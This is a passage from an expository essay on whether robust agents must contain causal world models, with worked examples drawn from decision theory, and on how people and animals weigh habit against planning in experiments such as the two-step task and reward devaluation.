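If the pump moves the lever, the pump will be running with probability $0.7q$. The best guess is "stopped" for small $q$ and becomes "running" once $0.7q$ exceeds one half. The mixture at which the two guesses are equally good is the critical one. If $p$ is the probability that the pump runs with the lever tied down and the power on, and $p$ is more than one half, then

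$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

An operator who switches at $q = 5/7$ has therefore revealed that $p$ is 0.7. The observer can estimate the switch point by drawing many values of $q$ at random and counting how often the operator says "stopped", since that share approaches $q_{\text{crit}}$.

The observer repeats the exercise with the lever tied in the up position. If the operator again switches at 5/7, the lever's position makes no difference to the pump, so no arrow runs from lever to pump. If the lever did control the pump, the pump would run 95% of the time with the lever up, and the operator would switch at about 0.52. The observer then lets the operator see the lever again and studies how the guesses depend on it to find out how the lever responds to the pump.

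In a larger problem, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, learning about one variable at a time while fixing all the others. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that a single kind of decision can reveal so much, including the relations between variables that the agent never observes. They ran the method on 1,000 simulated tasks, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the accuracy of the recovered graph depends on the agent's regret.

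The pump example shows why even a little regret hides weak effects. An operator who may lose up to 0.05 can switch anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, because a wrong guess in that range loses almost nothing. The observer's estimate of $p$ could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. If raising the lever increased the pump's running time only from 70% to 72%, the observer couldn't tell this from no effect, and the operator wouldn't need to know about it.

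### Coping with a few changes

The theorems concern agents that do well under all mixtures of changes to all the relevant variables. Few agents face anything like that, so the theorems don't imply that every successful agent has a causal model. If colleagues only ever tie the lever down, the operator needs to know only whether the pump then runs more than half the time. If they only ever tie it up, copying works without any causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

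A liking for sweetness can likewise keep leading a forager to energy through many changes. Droughts and late springs alter how much fruit there is and where it grows, but sugar still makes fruit sweet and still gives energy. The forager would need to know how sugar, sweetness and energy are causally related only if something changed sweetness without changing sugar, as the experimenter did with the calorie-free sweetener.

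An agent with time to relearn needs even less. The theorems require it to act well immediately after a shift. An operator who could visit the pump every day for a month after the lever was tied down would simply count how often it was running. A causal model could still shorten the month, depending on what had changed. Suppose that the pump moves the lever and begins to run only 20% of the time. An operator who had stored how often the pump runs, and how the lever responds to it, would have one number to relearn. Another might have stored how often the lever is up and what each position says about the pump, and would have to relearn all three numbers. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) reports a similar difference for pairs of variables, in which the causal model adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause. (Copying the lever would still be right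 90% of the time, so an operator who only had to guess would have nothing to relearn.)

The engineers can also learn the direction of causation from readings taken after a shift, without visiting the pump. If they cut the power and the lever drops more often than it used to, the pump must move the lever. An agent that already has a causal model but doesn't know which shift has occurred can keep track of several possibilities. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one method, in which the agent holds beliefs about both the current state of the world and which shift has occurred, and plans using both.

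### When decisions change the world

An agent that only guesses about a pump doesn't affect it, but most agents act on the things they care about. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to those cases but didn't prove it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, sets out the method. In its example, the agent's decision affects $B$, which may in turn affect $A$, and the agent earns 1 when its decision matches $A$. With $B$ fixed at 0, the agent changes its decision at $q = 5/7$, so $A$ must be 0 with probability 0.7. With $B$ fixed at 1, it changes its decision at $q = 5/9$, so $A$ must be 1 with probability 0.9. The probabilities of $A$ therefore depend on $B$,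 which reveals an arrow from $B$ to $A$.

The workshop version assumes that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows the part of the graph immediately around the decision, including how the decision changes the variables it affects directly. In one example, a program decides whether to turn on a sprinkler and earns a reward if the grass is wet, minus the cost of the water. The observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and recovers only the rest, such as how often it rains in each month. But we would probably most like to recover the effects of the agent's own actions.

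### New goals in the same world

An agent can also need knowledge because its goals change while the world stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal and then pursue it in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible and each reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible probability, whatever the goal. They proved that its policy then determines $P$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

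$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again uses the agent's choice between two options. Suppose that a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and must first pull either a red cord or a blue cord. If it pulls the red cord, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it pulls the blue cord, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely. If it changes from blue to red when $k$ reaches 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

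For $P = 0.3$ and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal. For goals of 10,001 steps, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal $P$ to within about 0.02. But for a rare event with $P = 0.001$, the permitted error for an optimal agent at 101 steps is more than four times $P$, so the agent may be unable to distinguish the event from one that never happens.

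Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as agents mastered longer goals.

None of this applies to an agent that cares only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent puts no limits on any single transition probability. Its choice can show that one action is more likely than another to produce the desired state, but not how likely either is to do so. Such an agent can still do well at a long task if its reward already reflects the future. Ng and colleagues used potentials to show that an agent with no foresight acts perfectly when its reward at every step is the change in value. The agent doesn't need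 to know what leads to what, because that knowledge went into the reward.

An agent that handles many long goals also needs to know less than Richens and Everitt's agent. Suppose the operator can now press buttons and knows how likely each combination of lever and pump states is a second after each button press. That is enough to plan for any goal involving the two. But these probabilities don't show whether, within that second, the lever moved the pump or the pump moved the lever. The operator would need to know which only if someone interfered with the lever or the pump. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals.

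*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random. A random agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because the robot, for example, could succeed half the time by tossing a coin to choose a cord, even if it knew nothing about the door. The paper also proved a version that requires the agent to master a much smaller set of goals.

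*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is no longer told which environment it is in. Suppose a courier reaches identical junctions in two towns and must turn left in one and right in the other. A good courier's memory at the junction has to differ between the towns. If a wrong turn loses 1 unit of reward and the courier loses at most 0.1 on average in each town, then, ignoring discounting, someone who saw only the courier's memory could name the town at least 90% of the time. Being able to name the town doesn't give that person a map of it. To recover the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues further assume that the memory can also predict the values of a set of extra test goals.

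### How much does one good policy contain?

An animal with fixed tastes, or a program trained for one task, doesn't receive a stream of new goals. For such agents, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) finds that a single optimal policy reveals exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

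A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. If nothing is known about the environment beforehand, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

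For an environment with 20 states and five actions, the size that Richens and colleagues tested, that comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. So an agent can be perfect at one task while its policy reveals only a small part of how its world works. The count depends on what an observer believes before seeing the policy. Harwood and colleagues allow any starting beliefs that treat all actions alike, but someone who already knew that the first action was usually best would learn less from seeing it in the policy.

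### Enough of the graph to act on

Many agents have only partial causal knowledge. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward from each choice. In a causal bandit, the options are interventions on variables in a causal graph. With ten two-valued variables, each of which the agent can fix at either value or leave alone, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 options. Without the graph, an agent could eventually find the best option by trying them all many times, but knowing which variables affect the reward would let it rule out most of them in advance.

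If no hidden variable affects both the payment and some other variable in the graph, the agent can do no better than to set the payment's direct causes. If there is such a variable, a different strategy may be better. Suppose a hidden coin toss puts food behind one of two doors, and a guide who has seen the coin will lead the way if asked. The door the agent enters is a direct cause of eating, but an agent that picks a door for itself eats half the time, while one that asks the guide always eats. An agent that didn't suspect a hidden cause would have no reason to ask the guide.

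Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, showed that an agent needs to detect only some hidden common causes to avoid overlooking an option that might be best, and worked out which ones. Their agent first learns the necessary part of the graph and then uses a standard bandit method on the remaining options. Its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent can manage with less causal knowledge than the theorems on shifts require because its environment stays the same throughout.

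A decision may not require a correct estimate of even one effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a treatment improves one group's health by 4 points and worsens another's by 1. One analyst estimates the effects as +9 and −3, and another as +3 and +0.5. The second analyst's estimates are closer to the truth for both groups, but only the first analyst would treat the right people, because the second would also treat the group that the treatment harms. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that data distorted by hidden common causes can therefore support decisions as well as clean data, and sometimes better. They also defend companies that choose whom to send an offer by predicting who will buy rather than estimating whom the offer would persuade. This works if the predictions rank customers roughly by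 how much the offer would persuade them, but a company can't know whether they do if it has never tested the offer on a random group.

This also explains why Richens and Everitt's agent needs to know so much more. For a single decision, the agent only has to know which option is better, but to choose correctly at every mixture, it has to switch at exactly the right value of $q$, which depends on the size of the effect.

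A causal graph with a wrong arrow can do more harm than an incomplete one. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, models people who have unlimited accurate data but fit it to a mistaken causal graph. In one example, half the population is healthy, a quarter diets, and dieting has no effect on health. Everyone who is unhealthy and doesn't diet has a chemical in their blood, and no one else does. The dieter wrongly believes that the diet lowers the chemical and that a low level improves health. Of the people without the chemical, 80% are healthy, so the dieter expects an 80% chance of good health. Without the diet, half of people have the chemical and none of those are healthy, so the dieter expects a 40% chance. The true chance is 50% either way. The dieter is trying to lower a chemical whose level is partly an effect of health, and accurate data seem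 to confirm that this works.

The mistake doesn't show up in the average forecast. If a quarter of people expect 80% and three quarters expect 40%, the average is 50%, which is correct. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* (2020), Spiegler proved that a person's forecasts are right on average, whatever the true probabilities are, if and only if the person's graph links every two variables that it treats as causes of a third. The dieter's graph is a chain, so it meets this condition.

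A farmer's causal graph might produce forecasts that are wrong on average. Suppose that a harvest succeeds only if both spring and summer are wet, that each is wet half the time, and that the two match in 90% of years. A farmer who thinks the two seasons are independent correctly expects no chance of success after a dry spring, but expects a 50% chance after a wet one, when the true chance is 90%. The farmer's forecasts average 25%, but 45% of harvests succeed. Adding an arrow between spring and summer, in either direction, would correct the average. A check on average forecasts would therefore detect the farmer's error but not the dieter's, which leads to a useless diet.

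### Does the agent have the model, or only the observer?

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean having learned a causal model. Someone could accept their proof and still object to the word. Suppose a harbourmaster owns a printed list of safe sailing times for every day of the year. An astronomer could work out the moon's cycle from the list, so it contains information about the moon. But the harbourmaster may never have heard that the moon causes tides, and the list would not help if a new breakwater changed how the harbour filled.

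The theorems show that an observer who knows the agent's goal could recover a model from its choices. The observer would have to ask a great many hypothetical questions and do all the calculation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

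The comparison with a printed list makes the theorems look a little weaker than they are, though. The harbourmaster's list has 365 entries, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent has to respond correctly to every value of $q$ between 0 and 1, for every combination of changes. No finite list could hold all those answers, so a real agent would have to work them out from something more compact. A causal model is an obvious candidate, but a large collection of rules such as "say 'running' if $q$ is above 5/7" would also work. The rules would contain the same information in a form much harder to use for anything else.

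The newer theorems are stronger than older arguments for internal models because they recover the environment's actual probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, a condition met even by a regulator that always does the same thing. The theorem is reputed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Savage's theorem of 1954 lets us describe a consistent chooser as having beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs need not be true.

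To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, but the representation only records where the pieces are, not what each move would lead to. Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circular reasoning. A test like this counts a network as having a model only if it responds sensibly when someone changes its representation of the world, and by Richens and Everitt's theorem, requiring that is close to assuming a causal model from the start.

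The distinction matters when an agent gets a new goal. An agent that holds a causal model of an environment can use it to work out a good policy for any other goal there, but an agent whose choices merely encode the model may not be able to. For example, the operator could guess correctly about the pump after every possible change and still not know what to do when first asked to get the lever up.

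## How do people and animals choose between stored values and working out consequences?

A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or only because pressing has been rewarded before. As long as nothing changes, an observer can't tell which. Psychologists call a choice model-based if the animal works out where each action leads and what the result is worth to it now, and model-free if the animal only compares values it has stored from past rewards.

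### Learning from surprise

A model-free learner corrects its stored values whenever an outcome surprises it. The surprise is called the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The error is the reward just received, plus the stored value of the next action, minus the stored value of the action just taken. The learner then adds a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate, to the old value, as in Q-learning. But unlike Q-learning, this rule uses the next action the learner actually takes instead of the best one, and it leaves out discounting because the tasks are short.

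Suppose a woman chooses between options A and B. Her choice takes her to a green room or a yellow room, where she chooses again and either wins a coin or gets nothing. She has stored values of 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C, one of the options in the yellow room. Her learning rate is 0.5, so she changes a stored value by half the error. She picks A, finds herself in the yellow room and picks C. The error for A is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so A's value falls to 0.45. Then she wins a coin. The error for C is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so C's value rises to 0.70.

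Models of human learning usually apply a fraction of this later surprise to the earlier choice's value too. If that fraction is 0.6, A's value rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, to 0.63, so she will tend to pick A again. The calculation takes little effort because it doesn't use the probability that A leads to the yellow room.

A model-based chooser does use it. Suppose A leads to the green room 70% of the time and B leads to the yellow room 70% of the time. The best green option is worth 0.50. The best yellow option was worth 0.40 before the win and 0.70 after it.

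| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out before the win | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47 | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.43 |
| Worked out after the win | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.64 |
| Stored after the win | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The coin makes the yellow room more attractive, and B is the better way to get there. So a planner who has just won after choosing A should switch to B.

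### Spoiling the food

Experimenters can separate the two kinds of choice in rats by lowering the value of a food. A rat first learns to press a lever for the food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter devalues the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers anything. The experimenter has to withhold the food because a model-free rat that tasted it again would quickly learn to stop pressing.

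A model-based rat works out that pressing the lever leads to food it no longer wants, so it presses less. A model-free rat has a high value stored for pressing, and nothing has happened at the lever to lower that value, so it keeps pressing. Real rats do both: they usually press less after moderate training, but often carry on after a great deal of it.

Damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, can affect whether animals adjust when a reward changes in value, and the effect depends on which part is damaged. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, animals with damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, fail to adjust. Rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral part still adjust when a reward loses value, even after long training.

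A rat that stops pressing a lever when the food pellet loses its worth may not have a causal model. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an alternative that takes less computation, the successor representation, in which the animal stores how often each situation follows an action and keeps the worth of each situation separately. If pressing brings a pellet 90% of the time and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. When the pellet's worth drops to 0, so does the value of pressing, without any planning. But if someone rewired the lever to a different feeder, the rat would have to relearn the stored frequencies from experience. Devaluation therefore shows that an animal keeps the outcome's worth separate from the action, but not that it knows how its actions bring the outcome about.

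### Trusting the more certain estimate

A brain that can both plan and look up stored values needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioural control*, proposed that the system with the less uncertain estimate should take control. Planning makes efficient use of scarce experience, because one new fact about a room immediately changes the value of every action that leads there. Stored values are simpler to use but need more experience to become accurate.

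Suppose, with invented figures, that after $n$ trials the variance of a stored value is $1/n$. The variance of a planned value is $0.2/n + 0.02$, where the second term comes from shortcuts in the calculation and never goes away. Planning is more reliable until

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{0.2}{n} + 0.02$$

which happens at $n = 40$. From then on the stored value should take over, so this rule explains why long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation. It also shows a weakness in using uncertainty as a guide. After a thousand presses the rat's stored value is very precise, but it precisely describes food that the rat used to want.

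People can show a similar change. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reviews a study by Gläscher and colleagues in which participants learned where each choice led before they were told what each destination was worth. At first they could choose well only by combining the two, and they did, but planning soon became less dominant.

### The two-step task

Devaluation separates the two systems only once, so researchers wanted a task that separates them on every trial. Daw, Gershman and colleagues described one in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). It works like the green and yellow rooms. Seventeen people completed 201 trials, each starting with a choice between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to one of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On that screen, participants chose between two more options, each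 with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

The revealing trials are those where a choice leads to the unusual screen:

| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat the first choice |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, reward | Repeat the first choice | Switch |
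| Unusual screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat the first choice |

Participants were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice whichever screen it had led to (the model-free effect), but the reward's effect also depended on whether the choice usually led to that screen (the model-based effect). In the individual estimates, 14 of the 17 people clearly showed the model-free effect and 10 showed the model-based effect, with seven showing both.

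Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that blends the two values of each first choice:

$$Q_{\text{net}} = w\,Q_{\text{MB}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}$$

A pure planner has $w = 1$, and someone who uses only stored values has $w = 0$. The median participant had $w = 0.39$. With that weight, the woman who won a coin in the yellow room would value A at about 0.60 and B at about 0.52, so she would still lean towards A. She would prefer B only if her $w$ were above about 0.69.

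The researchers also scanned participants' brains, expecting prediction errors in the ventral striatum to reflect only stored values. The signal instead reflected both stored values and values worked out by planning, and the influence of planning on the signal was stronger in people whose choices showed more planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two systems may be more closely integrated than the usual picture of separate, competing systems suggests. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, also point to evidence that the systems are intertwined. For example, an animal could use quiet moments to run through its model and update its stored values, so that its later choices would be quick but still take consequences into account.

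### What planning earns

If planning takes effort, people should do less of it when it adds little reward. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that the two-step task is such a case. They simulated players with every degree of planning and a wide range of learning rates and randomness, and found that players who planned more earned almost nothing extra.

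A rough calculation shows why. The chances of a reward stay between 25% and 75%, so the best option on one screen is on average only about 13 percentage points better than the best option on the other. The right first choice raises the probability of reaching the better screen from 30% to 70%. Someone who always made the right first choice would win only about 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.05 more rewards per trial than someone who always made the wrong one, or about 11 more in 201 trials. A model-free learner also gets part of this gain.

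Kool and colleagues widened the range of rewards, made the rewards drift faster, made each first choice always lead to the same destination, left only one option at each destination, and gave points directly instead of a chance of winning. No single change strengthened the link between planning and reward much, but together the five made it about 230 times stronger.

In the new version, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A planner who finds treasure on the red planet will choose the red-planet ship next time, whichever pair appears. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each ship, so a reward for one ship doesn't change the value of its counterpart in the other pair.

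The researchers recruited 406 people online and gave about half of them each version:

| | Original task | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on planning, $w$ | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between $w$ and reward above chance | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial at $w = 0$ | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward per trial at $w = 1$ | 0.525 | 1.25 |

People planned more where planning earned more reward. The correlation might arise partly because attentive people both planned more and made fewer careless choices, although the simulations, which varied only the weight on planning, are consistent with it. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because, as Kool and colleagues acknowledge, the predictable destinations or the possibility of losing points might have encouraged planning without anyone weighing its benefits.

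### Raising the stakes

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the stakes. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, told participants before some trials that their points would be multiplied by five. In the revised task, the median weight on planning among 98 people was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. In the original task, the medians for 100 people were 0.17 and 0.31, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

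These figures come from an analysis that allowed every feature of a person's learning to change with the stakes. In both tasks, people were more consistent in choosing the option they valued more when the stakes were high. So people playing the original version had noticed the stakes, but they didn't reliably respond by planning more.

This is hard to explain by uncertainty alone, because multiplying every payoff by five makes an accurate estimate more valuable without changing whether planning or a stored value gives the more accurate estimate.

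Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that people plan when the extra reward from planning is large enough to offset its cost. If $k$ is the stake, $R_{\text{MB}}$ and $R_{\text{MF}}$ are the average rewards from planning and from stored values, and $C$ is the cost of planning, the rule is

$$k\,(R_{\text{MB}} - R_{\text{MF}}) > C$$

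Suppose the effort of planning is equivalent to losing one point. Based on the gains estimated in the 2016 experiment, planning in the revised task gains 0.67 points per trial at normal stakes, which isn't worth the effort, but 3.35 points when rewards are multiplied by five, which is worth it. In the original task, the gain rises only from about 0.002 to 0.01 points, so planning isn't worthwhile at either stake. Planning only when the gain exceeds the effort resembles Russell and Subramanian's choice between fast and slow programs for a mail sorter, except that the brain has to learn from experience how much reward each system brings.

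Separate evidence indicates that planning takes mental effort. Kool and colleagues review experiments in which people who could choose between tasks avoided the more mentally demanding one unless it paid enough. In an experiment by Otto and colleagues, people showed almost no planning on two-step trials during which they had to remember two numbers. Magnetic pulses that disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for mental control, also made people rely more on stored values. Planning therefore takes attention that people could have used for something else.

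Taken literally, the rule implies that nobody should plan in the original two-step task, yet most groups of participants do some planning. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may expect planning to help because it is worthwhile more often in everyday life, or may assume that an experimenter who trains them thoroughly on the task's structure wants them to use that structure.

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn when planning is useful without being told the stakes. For 125 trials, one group of students usually saw the same pair of spaceships as on the previous trial, while another group usually saw the other pair. Repeating a successful choice works well when the same ships keep returning, but knowing which ships share a destination is more useful when the pairs alternate. Both groups then played 125 more trials in which repetition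 and alternation were equally common.

The 140 students received no bonus for their scores. In the second phase, the average weight on planning was 0.79 in the group used to alternation and 0.67 in the group used to repetition, so some of the difference in strategy seems to have persisted after the conditions that made it useful had ended. But a simpler analysis of how often people returned to the same planet after a good or bad surprise found no reliable difference between the groups. The difference in planning weights depends on the fitted model and is weaker evidence than the effect of stakes.

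### A wrong model can look like a habit

All these estimates assume that a planner knows how the task works. In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare argued in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people who plan with a mistaken model can appear to be using stored values. They found that fuller instructions led people to choose almost entirely by planning.

This could happen to the woman in the yellow room. Suppose that, after landing there, she wrongly decides that the odds have changed and that A now leads to the yellow room 60% of the time and B to the green room 60% of the time. She works out that A is worth 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62 and B only 0.58, so she repeats A. If she had won nothing, the same belief would have given her a reason to switch. Her choices would match the model-free column of the table on every row, even though she planned each one.

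The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes in the task's design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

Held and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on a strict division between two systems. They want to know how people learn to balance the costs and benefits of different strategies, and an efficient but incorrect model could be one of those strategies. This is a reasonable defence of the cost-benefit rule, but it makes $w$ harder to interpret, because a value of 0.39 may describe someone who consults stored values or someone who plans carefully with false beliefs. As they note, a wrong model also uses mental resources, so the second person may not have saved any effort.

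The revised task removes one source of confusion, since each ship always flies to the same planet. People still repeated a successful choice more often when the same pair of ships returned than when the other pair appeared, which a perfect planner would not do. Forgetting could explain some of this, because the task has six things to keep track of and more time usually passes before a person sees the other pair again. Kool and colleagues raise this possibility because participants carried over less from one pair to the other than even the model-free simulations predicted.

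### Choosing a goal by habit

A single decision can also involve both habit and planning. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who checks the traffic by habit before leaving the office. The check helps the person plan a route home, but checking may also take some planning, such as working out how to find the right radio station.

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris proposed that people often select a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it. This keeps planning manageable, because a person only has to work out a route to one café, for example, rather than compare everything she might do with the next hour. Someone who always goes for coffee at eleven may therefore plan a detour around a closed street without considering whether she wants coffee.

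A chance reward can reveal this arrangement. Suppose she finds a banknote on the way to the café, in a place she would have passed whatever she was doing. A planner would be no more inclined to go for coffee tomorrow, because going for coffee had nothing to do with finding the money. If her habit attached only to actions, she would be more inclined to leave by the same door. If it attached to goals, she would be more inclined to go for coffee, even by a different route. Cushman and Morris found this third pattern in people making a series of choices.

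A person can therefore reason well about how to reach a goal even if she hasn't reconsidered its value for years. In a devaluation test, she would behave partly like each kind of rat, adapting at once to a blocked route but slowly to a change in the goal's value.

### Leaving out obstacles

Even a person who plans doesn't have to include every detail. Lange and Kording describe how people form new causal models in unfamiliar situations and adjust the level of detail to the problem. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, from 2022, Ho and colleagues treated this as another balance between benefit and cost. In their account, a planner chooses a simplified picture $c$ of the task that maximises

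$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well a plan based on that picture works in the real task, and $C(c)$ is the cost of keeping the picture in mind.

Suppose a maze has six obstacles, and paying attention to one is worthwhile only if it saves the planner more than two steps. Overlooking a wall across the shortest path would lead to an eight-step detour, so the planner should take the wall into account. Overlooking a block in a far corner would add no steps, so the planner should leave it out. Ho and colleagues asked people to navigate mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should take into account.

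The theory describes which picture is best, but a planner can't calculate the best picture directly without considering all six obstacles. People presumably use clues that take less computation, such as whether an obstacle lies near the direct line to the exit.

In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo applied a similar idea to causes and found that people prefer a simpler causal description when the information it leaves out wouldn't affect their decisions. For example, if red mushrooms with spots made 90% of people ill, plain red ones made 60% ill, and brown ones were harmless, "red mushrooms make people ill" would leave out the difference between the two red kinds. A walker who would refuse either risk doesn't need that difference, but a doctor deciding how urgently to treat someone who ate a red mushroom might need to know whether it had spots.

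A model can also be simple because it is wrong. Lange and Kording note that people sometimes see causes where none exist to get a model they can work with. The walker's rule leaves out detail she doesn't need, but a false belief that red mushrooms become safe after rain would be just as simple and could kill her.

The experiments on stakes give good evidence that people calculate more when it earns them more, and the memory experiments show that they calculate less when their attention is needed elsewhere. But the tasks required little causal knowledge, and participants usually didn't have to discover it. Kool and colleagues and Held and colleagues trained people on where the spaceships went before the main task began. This tells us little about how much effort people would put into discovering causal structure for themselves, such as the fact that two ships fly to the same planet, which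 often takes more effort than calculating with it.

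## Why do means come to be pursued as ends?

Cushman and Morris explain habits of choosing a goal by the value stored for that goal, which can keep someone going for coffee at eleven long after she has stopped enjoying it. But people sometimes favour a means over its end even when the means is new to them and they know exactly what it will get them.

### Points that buy ice cream

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied what they call media, tokens such as points or money that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. A medium has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

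In one experiment, students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally more popular, so for most people the short task was better in both respects, and about three quarters of the students chose it. A separate group had the same two tasks but earned points, 60 for the short task and 100 for the long one. Between 50 and 99 points bought vanilla, and 100 bought pistachio. In this group, more than half chose the long task.

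The points made the long task look better, because it earned about 14 points a minute and the short one earned 10, even though the work and the ice cream were unchanged. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. The share of students choosing the long task rose from about a quarter to more than half, so the points probably changed the decision of at least one student in four. Nearly half of the students offered points still chose the short task, so a medium can distort choices without fully determining them.

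A medium can also create an illusion of certainty. Suppose one job pays one book and another pays 50 points. After the work is done, a draw decides whether 50 points buy two books or none. Because the points are guaranteed, it is easy to forget that getting any books depends on the draw.

The third illusion arises when each extra hour of work adds less value than the last. In an invented example, each hour earns 100 points and takes away 3 units of the worker's enjoyment. The prizes are worth 10 units for 100 points, 14 for 200, 16 for 300 and 17 for 400. The third hour adds 2 units and takes away 3, so the worker should stop after two hours, with 14 − 6 = 8 units. But because every hour earns the same 100 points, someone who goes by the points may work all four hours and end up with 17 − 12 = 5 units.

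A student in the second group might reasonably have taken the 100 points as a hint that pistachio was the better prize, even though the instructions said what the points would buy. The stakes were also tiny, and Kool and colleagues found that people calculate more when more is at stake. But research on money suggests that the effect can persist when the choice is important. Spiller and Ariely (2020) point out that people respond to the figure on a wage or a price tag even when its real value stays the same. With a year's income at stake, a worker may prefer a 2% raise when prices go up by 4% to a 2% pay cut when prices stay the same, though both leave her able to buy about 2% less.

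### A score in place of satisfied customers

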